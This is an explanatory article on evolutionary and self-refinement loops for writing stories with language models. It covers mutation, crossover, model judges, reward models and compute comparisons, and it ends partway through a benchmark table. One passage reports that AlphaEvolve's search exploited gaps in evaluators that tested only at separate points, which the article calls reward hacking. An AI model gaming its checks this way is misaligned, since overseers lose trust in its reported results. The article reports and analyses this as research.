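# Evolutionary and Self-Improvement Loops for Writing Stories with Language Models

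## The loop and its parts

In an evolutionary or self-improvement loop for story writing, a language model writes many stories, a scoring step ranks them, and the best ones are used to produce the next batch. A language model is a program that continues text based on which words tend to follow which in the very large body of writing it learned from. It picks each word partly at random, so ten identical requests produce ten different stories, some better than others. The loops rely on this variation to find better stories. Their vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating variation and natural selection.

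Suppose a writer wants a 500-word story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for someone else. The writer sends a model the request ten times and gets ten drafts. The writer then uses a separate prompt to have a model grade each draft from 1 to 10, and the grades range from 4 to 8. The writer keeps the top three, discards the rest, and asks for seven new drafts based on those three, for example by rewriting one with a less predictable ending or putting the keeper from one into the plot of another. There are now ten drafts again, and the grading starts again. After five rounds of new drafts, the writer takes the story with the highest grade.

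Each text in this competition is a *candidate*. Here the candidates are whole stories, but they could also be sentences, poems or premises. The ten that the writer holds at one time form the *population*, and one full round of writing, scoring and selecting is a *generation*. *Mutation* makes a new candidate by altering one parent, while *crossover* combines two or more parents. Older evolutionary programs did both by shuffling symbols more or less blindly, but a language model can be asked to do them in plain English. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loop for story premises, in which the model rewrites one premise fragment in response to criticism or fuses two.

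The *fitness signal* is the number or preference that decides which candidates survive. In the lighthouse run it comes from a *model judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, often with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The usual alternative is a *reward model*, which learns from recorded preferences to predict which of two texts people would like better. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes one collection of 43,827 such pairs, labelled by humans. These reward models return a number or a verdict, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) faults them for not explaining why one story is better.

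The grade of 8 on the winning lighthouse story is a *proxy score*. The story's *true quality* is what its intended readers would think of it after careful reading. The loop selects stories using only the proxy score, so it improves them for readers only as far as that score agrees with true quality.

The writer could have spent the same effort differently. Ten first drafts and five rounds of seven make 45 drafts in all, and the model could have written all 45 independently from the original request, with the writer keeping the one that graded highest. That is *best-of-N*, with N = 45. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, treat it as one end of a scale. A budget of C calls to the model splits into T generations of N candidates each:

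C = T × N

At T = 1 the whole budget goes into a single generation, which is best-of-N. At T = C the model revises one line of work C times in a row. Experiments tested the range of splits on three geometry puzzles, including packing 26 circles. A program scores every answer exactly, and 1.0 equals the best published result. With 128 calls, the best split beat best-of-N by up to 0.119. The gain was only 0.016 on a puzzle about the distances between 16 points, where there was little room left for improvement. On some puzzles, ten runs with identical settings had very different final scores, with several stuck at a low score.

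These gains slightly overstate the loop's benefit because they use the best split, chosen in hindsight, and they may not carry over to fiction. The same comparison still applies to stories. If several generations of stories are no better than the same number of independent drafts, selection between rounds has only made the process more complicated.

### Search and self-improvement

In the lighthouse run, only the stories improve. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, stay the same from the first generation to the last. This design is called *search*. In the other design, *self-improvement*, training on the winning stories changes the model's weights so that its first drafts are better next time. The training can teach the model to imitate the winners, or it can use *reinforcement learning* (RL), which adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more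 likely.

The choice between search and self-improvement affects how much compute is needed and how far a scoring error spreads. Search repeats its work for every story because the model doesn't change, so its first drafts remain uneven. Self-improvement needs compute for training only once, and the training may help with requests that nobody tried during the loop. But if the judge overrates ornate similes, a search run produces one overwritten story, which the writer can throw away, while training on the highest-scoring stories could produce a model whose stories are all overwritten.

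*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used both designs in sequence. Its candidates were Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, and a simulator scored each program by having its robot walk. The search started from one mediocre hand-written program and produced hundreds of thousands of working ones, in a domain absent from the model's training data. Those programs then became training data for a new model, and RL trained an extended version of that model to output a robot suited to a given terrain. The search stage can easily be used without the retraining. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which applied the search to stories and poems, did not change the model's weights and mentioned retraining only as an option.

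### From evolved limericks to evolved programs

Researchers were using evolutionary methods to generate poems well before language models could write them. Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson (2000) proposed writing poems by stochastic hillclimbing, which makes random changes and favours those that raise a score. *An evolutionary algorithm approach to poetry generation* (Manurung, 2003) defined the goal as a text that is grammatical, meaningful and poetic.

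*Using Genetic Algorithms to Create Meaningful Poetic Text*, by Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson, describes the resulting system, McGonagall, which scored poems by calculation and had no judge with any sense of literature. Its rules for building candidates allowed only grammatical sentences. To score metre, a program compared the poem's pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables with a target pattern, found the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one into the other with the lowest total penalty, and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. To score meaning, it matched the logical statements in the poem against a target list: there is a lion, it has a head, the head is big. The system evolved forty candidates for 500 generations.

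With metre as the only criterion, the best limerick scored a perfect 1.00 but was nonsense. It opens "They play. An expense is a waist." and goes on to a lion that dwells in a dish. Hilaire Belloc's comic poem "The Lion" scored 0.787 against its own metre. With meaning as the only criterion, the system reached 0.99 and produced clear, clumsy prose. When the fitness signal was the average of the two scores, no run got past 0.83, and the best candidate ended "A waist, that is its waist, it is small." The metre score worked as designed, but it covered very little of what a reader wants from a limerick.

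McIntyre and Lapata (2010), in *Plot Induction and Evolutionary Search for Story Generation*, were, as far as they knew, the first to apply a genetic algorithm to stories. Their program recorded from 437 fairy tales which events tend to follow which for each kind of character. Given an opening such as "the princess loves the prince", it used these records to generate a population of short plots. Crossover cut two plots at the same place and swapped the tails, so crossing "rescue, marriage, baby" with "rescue, love, kiss" gave "rescue, marriage, kiss" and "rescue, love, baby". Mutation could change a castle into a temple, switch the order of two events or replace a whole sentence. The fitness signal was a coherence score from a model trained to tell real stories from copies with their sentences shuffled. This score was an early learned substitute for a reader's judgment, though the model wasn't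 trained on anyone's preferences.

Fifty-six volunteers then rated five-sentence stories from 1 to 5. Evolved stories averaged 2.48 for coherence and 2.36 for interest. Stories from the same plot-generation method without evolution averaged 2.36 and 2.14, and only the difference in interest was statistically significant. This is odd because the fitness signal did not measure interest, though McIntyre and Lapata had argued that crossover and mutation alone would produce interesting stories. The gain was also small. Stories made of random sentences from the fairy tales scored 2.20 for interest, and a typical evolved passage reads "The child begs the bird to listen. The bird dresses up the child."

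Part of the trouble was that a random change to a plot or a program usually breaks something, and a useful revision often needs several changes that fit together. To measure how much a language model helps, Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a short function and counted how often a single mutation repaired all of them. Conventional random mutation never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 attempts, but a small model trained on programmers' recorded edits did. Fiction also needs coordinated changes, since a new ending may require a new clue on the first page.

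Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this kind of mutation to open mathematical problems (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). It kept the model's weights frozen. Each step took two programs from the population, put them in a prompt in order of score, and had the model write the next version. An evaluator ran the new program, scored its output, and discarded the program if it crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid answer. After about a million samples from the model, the loop found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

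AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code instead of single functions and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, an improvement on a method from 1969. The team also applied the system to more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and beat it in a fifth. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the system in designing its AI chips.

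### Why a story is harder to score than a program

All these results depend on an evaluator that nobody has for fiction. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task *verifiable* when its answers can be checked objectively against a definite truth. The reward then comes from comparing the model's answer, ŷ, with the correct answer, y(x), to a problem x. Code is also verifiable, because a machine can run it. A task is *non-verifiable* when the criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity, and the reward then has to come from people or from models that stand in for them. The lighthouse request has no y(x), because thousands of different stories would satisfy it and readers would disagree about which are good.

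Romera-Paredes and colleagues list the conditions under which FunSearch works best, and fiction fits them badly. The first is an efficient evaluator. McIntyre and Lapata's algorithm could run 10,000 plots through as many as 5,000 generations, which is up to 50 million scorings, while their human ratings covered 48 stories. Readers could check the results of such a search but could not score enough plots to guide it. The score should also register small improvements, not just success or failure. A model judge can easily give one draft a 7 and the next an 8, but that difference may not correspond to anything a reader would notice. The last condition is a fixed skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. A novelist can keep a plot outline fixed and vary the prose, but changing the narrator in chapter one affects every later page.

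Bad programs are also easier to detect than bad stories, because many of them do not run. FunSearch could discard these without judging their quality. A dull story can be grammatical, so a person or a model has to read it to find out that it is dull.

The loop therefore uses stand-ins for readers, but there is a limit to how well they can judge writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that, for reward models, preferences from people who are not expert writers cannot certify expert writing, however many a project collects. It proposes deriving the reward from texts that experts have already written. This gives the loop a better model of good prose, but the reward is still a prediction about readers.

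Loops that evolve programs can also exploit their evaluators. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". When a quantity had to stay positive everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at separate points, the system could find constructions that exploited the gaps between them. This is *reward hacking*, gaining score through a flaw in the judge rather than through better work, and it happened even though the evaluators were largely deterministic code. Because "positive everywhere" has an exact meaning, the mathematicians could recognise a false success without relying on the evaluator, and then write a stricter test. Someone who suspects that a judge has been rewarding the wrong lighthouse stories has no such definition to check against and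 has to go back to readers to find out.

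## Making new drafts from old ones

Best-of-N sends the model the same request every time. A loop puts earlier drafts into the prompt, and it can do this in several ways, which differ in how much of a parent survives in its offspring. Suppose the lighthouse population includes these three invented openings:

> Every night at nine, Morag lit the lamp. On Tuesday a letter came for a man named Ellis, who had never lived on the island. She put it in the drawer with the spare wicks.

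> The supply boat brought flour, paraffin and a box of sheet music that nobody had ordered. By spring Anders could play most of it.

> When the wireless broke, Ingrid read last week's forecast to the gulls. It was right four days out of five.

The table takes Morag's opening through four methods. The prompts and offspring are also invented.

| Method | What goes into the prompt | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
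| Parents as examples | All three openings, one after another, and nothing else | "The relief keeper never came. Tomas signed the log in both their names and drew both their wages." |
| Instructed rewriting | Morag's opening and the request "Make the keeper open the letter" | "Every night at nine, Morag lit the lamp. On Tuesday a letter came for a man named Ellis, who had never lived on the island. She steamed it open. His sister was asking if he had forgiven her, so on Wednesday Morag wrote back that he had." |
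| Revision from comments | Morag's opening and a judge's comment: "The last sentence closes the matter. Show that the letter stays on her mind." | "Every night at nine, Morag lit the lamp. On Tuesday a letter came for a man named Ellis, who had never lived on the island. She put it in the drawer with the spare wicks, and changed the wick three times before Friday." |
| Fusing two parents | Morag's and Anders's openings and a request to combine them | "On Tuesday a box of sheet music came for a man named Ellis, who had never lived on the island. Morag put it away with the spare wicks. By spring she could play most of the left hand." |

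### Parents as examples

The first method relies on a basic habit of language models: given a few items of one kind, they continue the list with another. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, turned this into an evolutionary operator:

offspring = ψ(LLM(φ(x₁, …, xₖ)))

Here φ joins k randomly chosen parents into a prompt, usually with line breaks between them, and ψ extracts the new candidates from the text the model writes next. The algorithm discards invalid output, then scores and selects candidates as usual. The prompt needs no instruction, though a heading that stated the goal helped a lot in evolving prompts for an image generator.

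More parents make the pattern clearer. In a toy test on strings of six binary digits, three parents were enough for a small model to reliably produce valid new strings. Four parents gave the most new strings, and with five the model more often copied a parent exactly. The best number may differ for stories, which can vary far more.

With this method, a new draft inherits only loosely from its parents. The Tomas opening has their setting and dry last line, but not Morag or her letter. The method suits a search for premises or first lines, where the writer wants more of the same kind. It isn't useful for repairing a particular story, and with three 500-word parents the model has to read 1,500 words before it writes anything.

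Meyerson and colleagues also evolved English sentences. They started from three gloomy quotations, including Homer Simpson's "The lesson is, never try", and tried to make each one as cheerful as possible at a range of distances from the original. A sentiment classifier scored the sentences for fitness. Each run produced 2,500 offspring, as did a control that used only the three original quotations as parents. Evolution beat the control for all three quotations.

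The loop and the control produced the same number of candidates, so the gain came from feeding the winners back in. But the control was weak, since a model that continues a list of gloomy quotations tends to write gloomy ones. Asking a model for cheerful versions would have been a harder test. Some of the winners were also poor sentences, because the classifier measured little besides cheerfulness. One repeated "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times, and others broke off halfway.

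### Instructions and criticism

In instructed rewriting, the model is given one parent draft and told what to change. Most of Morag's opening survives, and the writer can choose how it changes, but somebody has to know what to ask for. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used this kind of rewriting on poems.

Revision from comments hands that job to a judge, which can be the same model under a different prompt. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the procedure as three calls to one model M, with x as the original request:

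y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

The first call writes a draft, the second criticises it and the third rewrites it. The three p terms are the prompts for these calls. All earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, which should help the model avoid repeating a mistake but means each round takes more compute than the last. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. It normally returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

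The feedback prompt contains example comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a specific fix. On a task that reversed the sentiment of a passage, ChatGPT's preference score was 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Specific comments mattered much less for inventing acronyms, where the scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0. None of the seven tasks involved writing a story.

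When a revision failed, the cause was usually bad feedback. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions of code and maths answers. In 61% the feedback proposed the wrong fix, in 33% it put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% the model misapplied a good suggestion. On maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so the model had little to revise and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar with newer models on 30 competition problems. The prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to fix the problems it had found, and independent attempts generally worked better than successive ones.

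A story critic can miss a plot hole just as easily. It can also object to something that was working, and no test will show if the revision made the story worse.

Fusion requires a model that can reconcile two parent drafts. McIntyre and Lapata's program could only swap the tails of two plots. In the table's example of fusion, the sheet music replaces the letter, and the ending changes to fit. StorySpark also gives the model the judge's comments on both parents, so the request can list the strengths worth keeping.

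### Choosing the unit of change

The four methods work on anything from a sentence to a whole story. Replacing one 20-word sentence in a 500-word story requires writing a twenty-fifth as much text as a new draft. It reduces the work of judging much less, because the judge still has to read the story to tell whether the new sentence fits.

StorySpark works on the pieces of a premise in a fixed order: background, character, event, ending, twist. A twist means little by itself, so Yang and colleagues have a model write a temporary premise around each candidate piece and score that premise. Competing candidates share all the earlier pieces, so a difference in score is easier to trace to one decision. But those earlier pieces are fixed, so if the best twist needs a different background, the search can only reach it through another branch that already has that background.

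Rewriting the whole story at once lets a model make all the changes that a new ending needs, but it can also change sentences that were already good. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models, each of which rewrote what it received. Biases too small to notice in a single rewrite added up over the chain, and the texts drifted towards typical levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. A distinctive narrator could plausibly fade in the same way over ten generations.

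*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. A story loop that keeps only the latest draft could waste rounds in the same way, cutting a paragraph in round two and restoring it in round four.

A loop can also evolve the prompt that produces the stories. Prompts are the most reusable thing to evolve, since one good prompt can produce hundreds of stories, but each takes many drafts to score. The same prompt produces both good and bad drafts, so a single draft is weak evidence of the prompt's quality. If a fair test takes ten 500-word stories, every candidate prompt requires 5,000 words of writing and ten judgments.

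Shortening the test can also make the winner look better than it is. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied small programs that decide how to call a language model on competition maths questions. Automated searches picked winners on a small set of questions, and the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new ones. A hand-written program that took the most common of several answers lost only about 5% and did best of all. Some of the drop probably came from the new questions being harder. The rest is to be expected when a search tries dozens of candidates on a noisy test and keeps the luckiest.

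### How many rounds of revision

The first revision tends to help most. When Madaan and colleagues had models write a sentence containing 20 to 30 required words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after the next two. The score for code efficiency rose from 22.0 to 27.0, then more slowly to 28.8.

The gains from revising stories also tend to come in the first few rounds. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) paired a model that writes with one that edits, and the first revision raised scores the most. After two or three rounds, some stories had a perfect score, and further changes could make them worse. In *LLM Review* (2026), where several models comment on each other's creative writing, most qualities peaked at three rounds, and adding more commentators lowered every score.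 *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (2024) revised 300 story plans and found a trade-off between creativity and coherence, which made it hard to name a best number of rounds. These results compare a text with its earlier versions, so they don't show whether the same effort spent on fresh drafts would have produced something better.

The longest of these tests is by Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*. They took 50 problems each in scientific ideas, coding and maths, and had four models revise every answer until there were twelve versions. Some prompts were vague, such as "make it better". Others named a direction, such as "Make this idea more novel and surprising". At each turn the model saw only its previous answer and the instruction, never the original problem. The team measured drift by turning each answer into a vector V that represents its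 meaning and comparing version t with the first:

drift(t) = 1 − cos(V(1), V(t))

A drift of 0 means that the two versions have the same meaning, as far as the vectors can tell.

The models differed widely on ideas, the task closest to fiction. When asked for novelty, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a drift of 0.734 and was still using mostly new phrases in the twelfth version, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted only 0.384. Llama's last answer was more than 16 times as long as its first, but under 9% of its phrases were new. For all the models, the big changes came in the first few turns, and the answers had settled by the fifth. Asking for novelty made the ideas more original early on and less feasible later.

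Claude's first answers to coding problems passed the tests up to 90% of the time, but by the fourth version the pass rate was often close to zero. This is probably partly because the later prompts left out the original problem. Without it, a model trying to improve a correct program may turn it into one that does something else. A story loop can avoid this by keeping the writer's brief in every prompt.

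In maths, by contrast, asking the model to explain each step in more detail kept helping, and 82% of Llama's final answers were correct under that prompt. Javaji and colleagues did not compare revision with twelve independent attempts, so the late successes show that long revision can work on hard maths problems, but not whether it is the best use of twelve calls. Since a story has no correct answer, the results for ideas are the better guide, and they suggest stopping early or changing the instruction.

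Repeated rewriting also seems to converge in other settings. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes work on code readability in which the first rewrites made large changes and later versions grew increasingly similar.

### More generations of recipes

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested a full evolutionary loop on a task with no correct answer. It adapted FunSearch to write entries for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American baking competition. Each entry needed a title, at most ten ingredients, exactly one official Pillsbury product, under 30 minutes of preparation and a short personal story. The system kept several separate groups of recipes, called islands, and built each prompt from high-scoring recipes on one island. It then wrote a new recipe rather than editing an old one.

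A model judge inside the loop scored every recipe with a rubric based on the contest's own. Taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal made up 70% of the score, and the personal story made up the other 30%. After the search, four models rated each run's best recipe from 1 to 5 for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, qualities adapted from a standard creativity test.

More iterations did not raise those ratings. The average was 3.92 after 5 iterations, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30. When the team cut the loop to a single iteration, the score from the judge inside the loop fell from 4.71 to 4.00, while the final creativity rating stayed at roughly 4.1. So the loop improved the recipes on its own rubric but not on a different measure of creativity. The team made no comparison at equal compute, but the longer runs used more compute and their ratings were about the same.

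In a second experiment with 180 recipes, Anderson and colleagues varied the size of the judge inside the loop and the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Recipes selected by a judge with 17 billion parameters scored 0.16 lower for creativity than those selected by a judge with 8 billion. This is surprising because the larger model was also one of the four final raters, so any bias towards its own choices should have raised their scores. Temperature mattered only at its lowest setting, which reduced originality.

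However, judge size and temperature together explained only about 2% of the variation in the creativity ratings, and two judges are too few to show that smaller ones are better in general. All the ratings also came from models. The 30 human entries averaged 3.64, below the generated recipes, but the same kind of scoring did not rank the real winner first. The personal stories were the only narrative in the experiment. They counted during the search, but the final ratings left them out because the human entrants' stories weren't public.

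### Loops against independent drafts

Madaan and colleagues checked whether their gains came only from generating more text. People preferred Self-Refine's output to every one of four independent ChatGPT drafts. But the comparison favoured revision, because four drafts take four calls to the model, while four rounds of criticism and rewriting take up to nine, with longer prompts.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods using equal numbers of tokens, the units of text that a model writes, including those used for criticism. It tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. The baseline was to sample many answers and take the most common one. No method reliably beat this baseline in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own work. Self-Refine was still significantly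 worse than the baseline with the largest model.

Picking the most common answer won't work for fiction, because no two lighthouse stories are the same. Someone or something has to judge which story is best, and Mirzaei's results on that kind of choice are less encouraging. Letting the smallest model pick the best of the same eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower on the two benchmarks than taking the most common answer. With the largest model, the gap was 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Much stronger models are now available, and they may choose better. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result on reasoning tasks, with successive refinement ahead of parallel sampling at matched compute on several newer and larger open models. Whether refinement or parallel sampling works better is therefore unsettled even for problems with a correct answer.

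Gideoni and colleagues compared three methods of generating code on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The most sophisticated was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. The simplest sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The third generated a batch of programs, put a random few of those that ran into the prompt for the next batch, and continued for several generations. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems.

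The second simple method had generations and parents but did not use scores to choose the parents. Showing the model earlier attempts apparently helped, while careful selection between rounds added little measurable benefit. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the margins are uncertain. AlphaEvolve did far better on one of the nine problems, probably with a much larger budget. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, while both simple methods reached 438.

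Restating one of the nine problems to make it easier to search mattered more than any of the methods. With the new statement, all three methods improved the score from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve had previously lowered it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. For a story, the nearest equivalent is probably a better brief.

The strongest evidence for loops comes from a task that involves writing. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) asked a model to hide a list of numbers in a poem in the style of a given children's author. The model had to invent a code, such as "rooster" for 10 and "flowers" for 20, and use the code words in the right order. Best-of-N solved 1 of 101 problems, revising drafts in sequence solved 20, and evolutionary search solved 47. The average cost per problem was $0.19 for best-of-N, $0.33 for evolutionary search and $3.20 for sequential revision.

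The unequal budgets can't explain the result, because doubling the number of independent drafts would at most double the expected number of successes, still leaving best-of-N at about 2. The task suits a loop because a poem with nine of twelve code words in place is a useful parent, and the next version can keep those nine. Success meant only that the message was hidden correctly, so a successful poem could still be bad.

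Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, studied why some models gain more than others from the same loop. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, equations and prompts for summarising dialogue, with 30 generations of ten offspring each. Models that did equally well without a loop often ended with very different scores. The successful models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to their best candidates. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score.

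Part of this is close to true by definition, since a run that often beats its own record will usually end with a good result. But Zhang and colleagues also mixed models within a run to change how much refining it did, and the results changed as predicted. Lineages in evolved code are short as well. In the 100-iteration runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the iterations went into branches that did not lead to it.

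These comparisons suggest that a story loop needs a way to tell when a small change has made a good draft slightly better if it is to beat many fresh drafts, though none of them used stories with human readers as the judges. A program can check for this kind of improvement when the task is to include code words in a poem. For Morag's wick, the judge has to notice that one added clause improved the ending and grade the new version higher for that reason.

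## Scoring a story

The fitness signal can come from readers' votes, a reward model trained to predict such votes, a prompted judge, or a calculation that involves no opinion. Researchers usually test a signal on pairs of texts where people have picked a favourite, and count how often it agrees with their choice. Random guessing would agree half the time. The result depends on who chose and how different the texts were, so 65% on one collection of pairs can be more impressive than 78% on another.

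### From votes to pairs

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used Reddit votes to build 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to prompts and others vote for the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the winner.

Reddit readers didn't compare the two stories side by side, so raw vote counts can mislead. A story that appears early has more time to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser. Every story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner's lead had to be at least a quarter of its own votes, so 14 to 10 qualified but 13 to 10 didn't. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so the team removed pairs until length gave neither side an advantage.

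This filtering helped more than extra data did. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% agreement with the votes. Another, trained without the length balancing, reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. Both had many times more training pairs.

The votes reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while many losers felt dry. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losers. A statistical analysis linked winning to a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts and to witty dialogue, and losing to long explanations of an invented world. A story with a quiet detail like Morag's drawer of spare wicks might do badly there, even if it is exactly what a literary magazine's editors want.

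### The Bradley-Terry model

A loop needs scores for new stories that nobody has voted on. The standard way to get them from pairs is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each story a single number r and assumes that the chance of one story beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

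The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In a reward model, a language model reads the story and outputs r. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss over all the recorded pairs:

L = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose the reward model gives one lighthouse story 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that readers prefer the first is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If they did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the scores moved to 1.3 and 0.3, the probability would rise to 0.73 and the loss would fall to 0.31. If readers preferred the second story instead, the loss at the original scores is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the other direction more than twice as hard.

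Once trained, the model scores each story separately, so ranking the 45 drafts of the lighthouse run takes 45 readings, whereas comparing every draft with every other would take 990 comparisons. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The formula also assumes that all readers share one ranking. If half the readers love twists and the other half hate them, a story with a twist gets a middling score that matches neither group's opinion.

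LitBench's test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 or later, while the training stories are all older. The best Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes on 78% of these pairs. A generative reward model, which reads both stories and outputs "A" or "B", did almost as well. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73%.

Those stories were all written by people, but a loop has to choose between stories written by a model. To test the Bradley-Terry model on such stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowd workers the highest- and lowest-scoring stories from each set of 64. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues regard this as evidence that the Bradley-Terry model works on new stories, but the preference is small given that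 the pairs were the top and bottom of 64 candidates. The crowd workers may not share Reddit's taste, and stories by one model may differ too little for readers to have a clear favourite. A loop could easily face both problems.

### Prompted judges

A model judge can score stories from a prompt alone, without training pairs. In the simplest setup, it gives each story one number, as in the lighthouse run. This takes little compute, but many drafts get the same grade.

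With a rubric, the judge grades each criterion separately and a program combines the grades using fixed weights:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Whoever sets the weights decides what kind of story the loop will favour. Suppose plot and character each have a weight of 0.4 and language has 0.2. A story graded 8 for plot, 6 for character and 7 for language scores 7.0, and so does one graded 6, 8 and 7. If the weight on plot rises to 0.5 and the weight on character falls to 0.3, the first story scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8.

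The judge can also read two stories and name the better one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gets a finer signal from this by reading the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word:

preference for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.18, the preference for A is 0.75. The method also works with models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Because a story's position in the prompt can affect the judge's preference, Fein and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

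They also tried several prompts for each family of judges and kept the most accurate one. Some prompts had the judge consider imagery and tension, while others had it predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. The 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore reflects some tuning. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the smallest open models were below 60%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

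*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of 200 retold stories. Gemini's scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human annotators, compared with 0.40 between one annotator and the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because a median of three people is steadier than a median of two, but Gemini still matched the group's opinion about as well as one more reader would have. Two open models built for evaluation had correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

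Judges also agree fairly well with one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with several other current models as judges of creative writing tasks. Gemini's agreement with them averaged 0.72 for novelty and 0.61 for quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper points out that this shows consistency, not correctness, since judges that share a mistake will also agree. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, used Gemini 3 Flash for the training reward and mostly GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to evaluate the results. This makes it less likely that a high final score reflects only the training judge's preferences.

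### Learning from edits

Edits also record taste, and they show exactly what the editor wanted to change. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and students from master's programmes in creative writing then improved. The edited version counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The team used 1,000 of these pairs to train reward models to pick the better paragraph, predict the scores, or do both. The best reward model was trained to do both. It was fairly small but outperformed versions built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

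To test these models, the team assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 judgments from five sources. The table gives the percentage of judgments matched by the best reward model and by OpenAI's o3, the strongest general model in the test.

| Source | Judgments | What the pairs contain | Whose taste | o3 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Long stories by people and models | Experts | 85.4 | 80.6 |
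| LAMP | 1,206 | Model paragraphs and edited versions | Experts | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | A prize-winning author's passage and a student's imitation | Experts | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Human and model passages | Experts | 67.7 | 99.8 |
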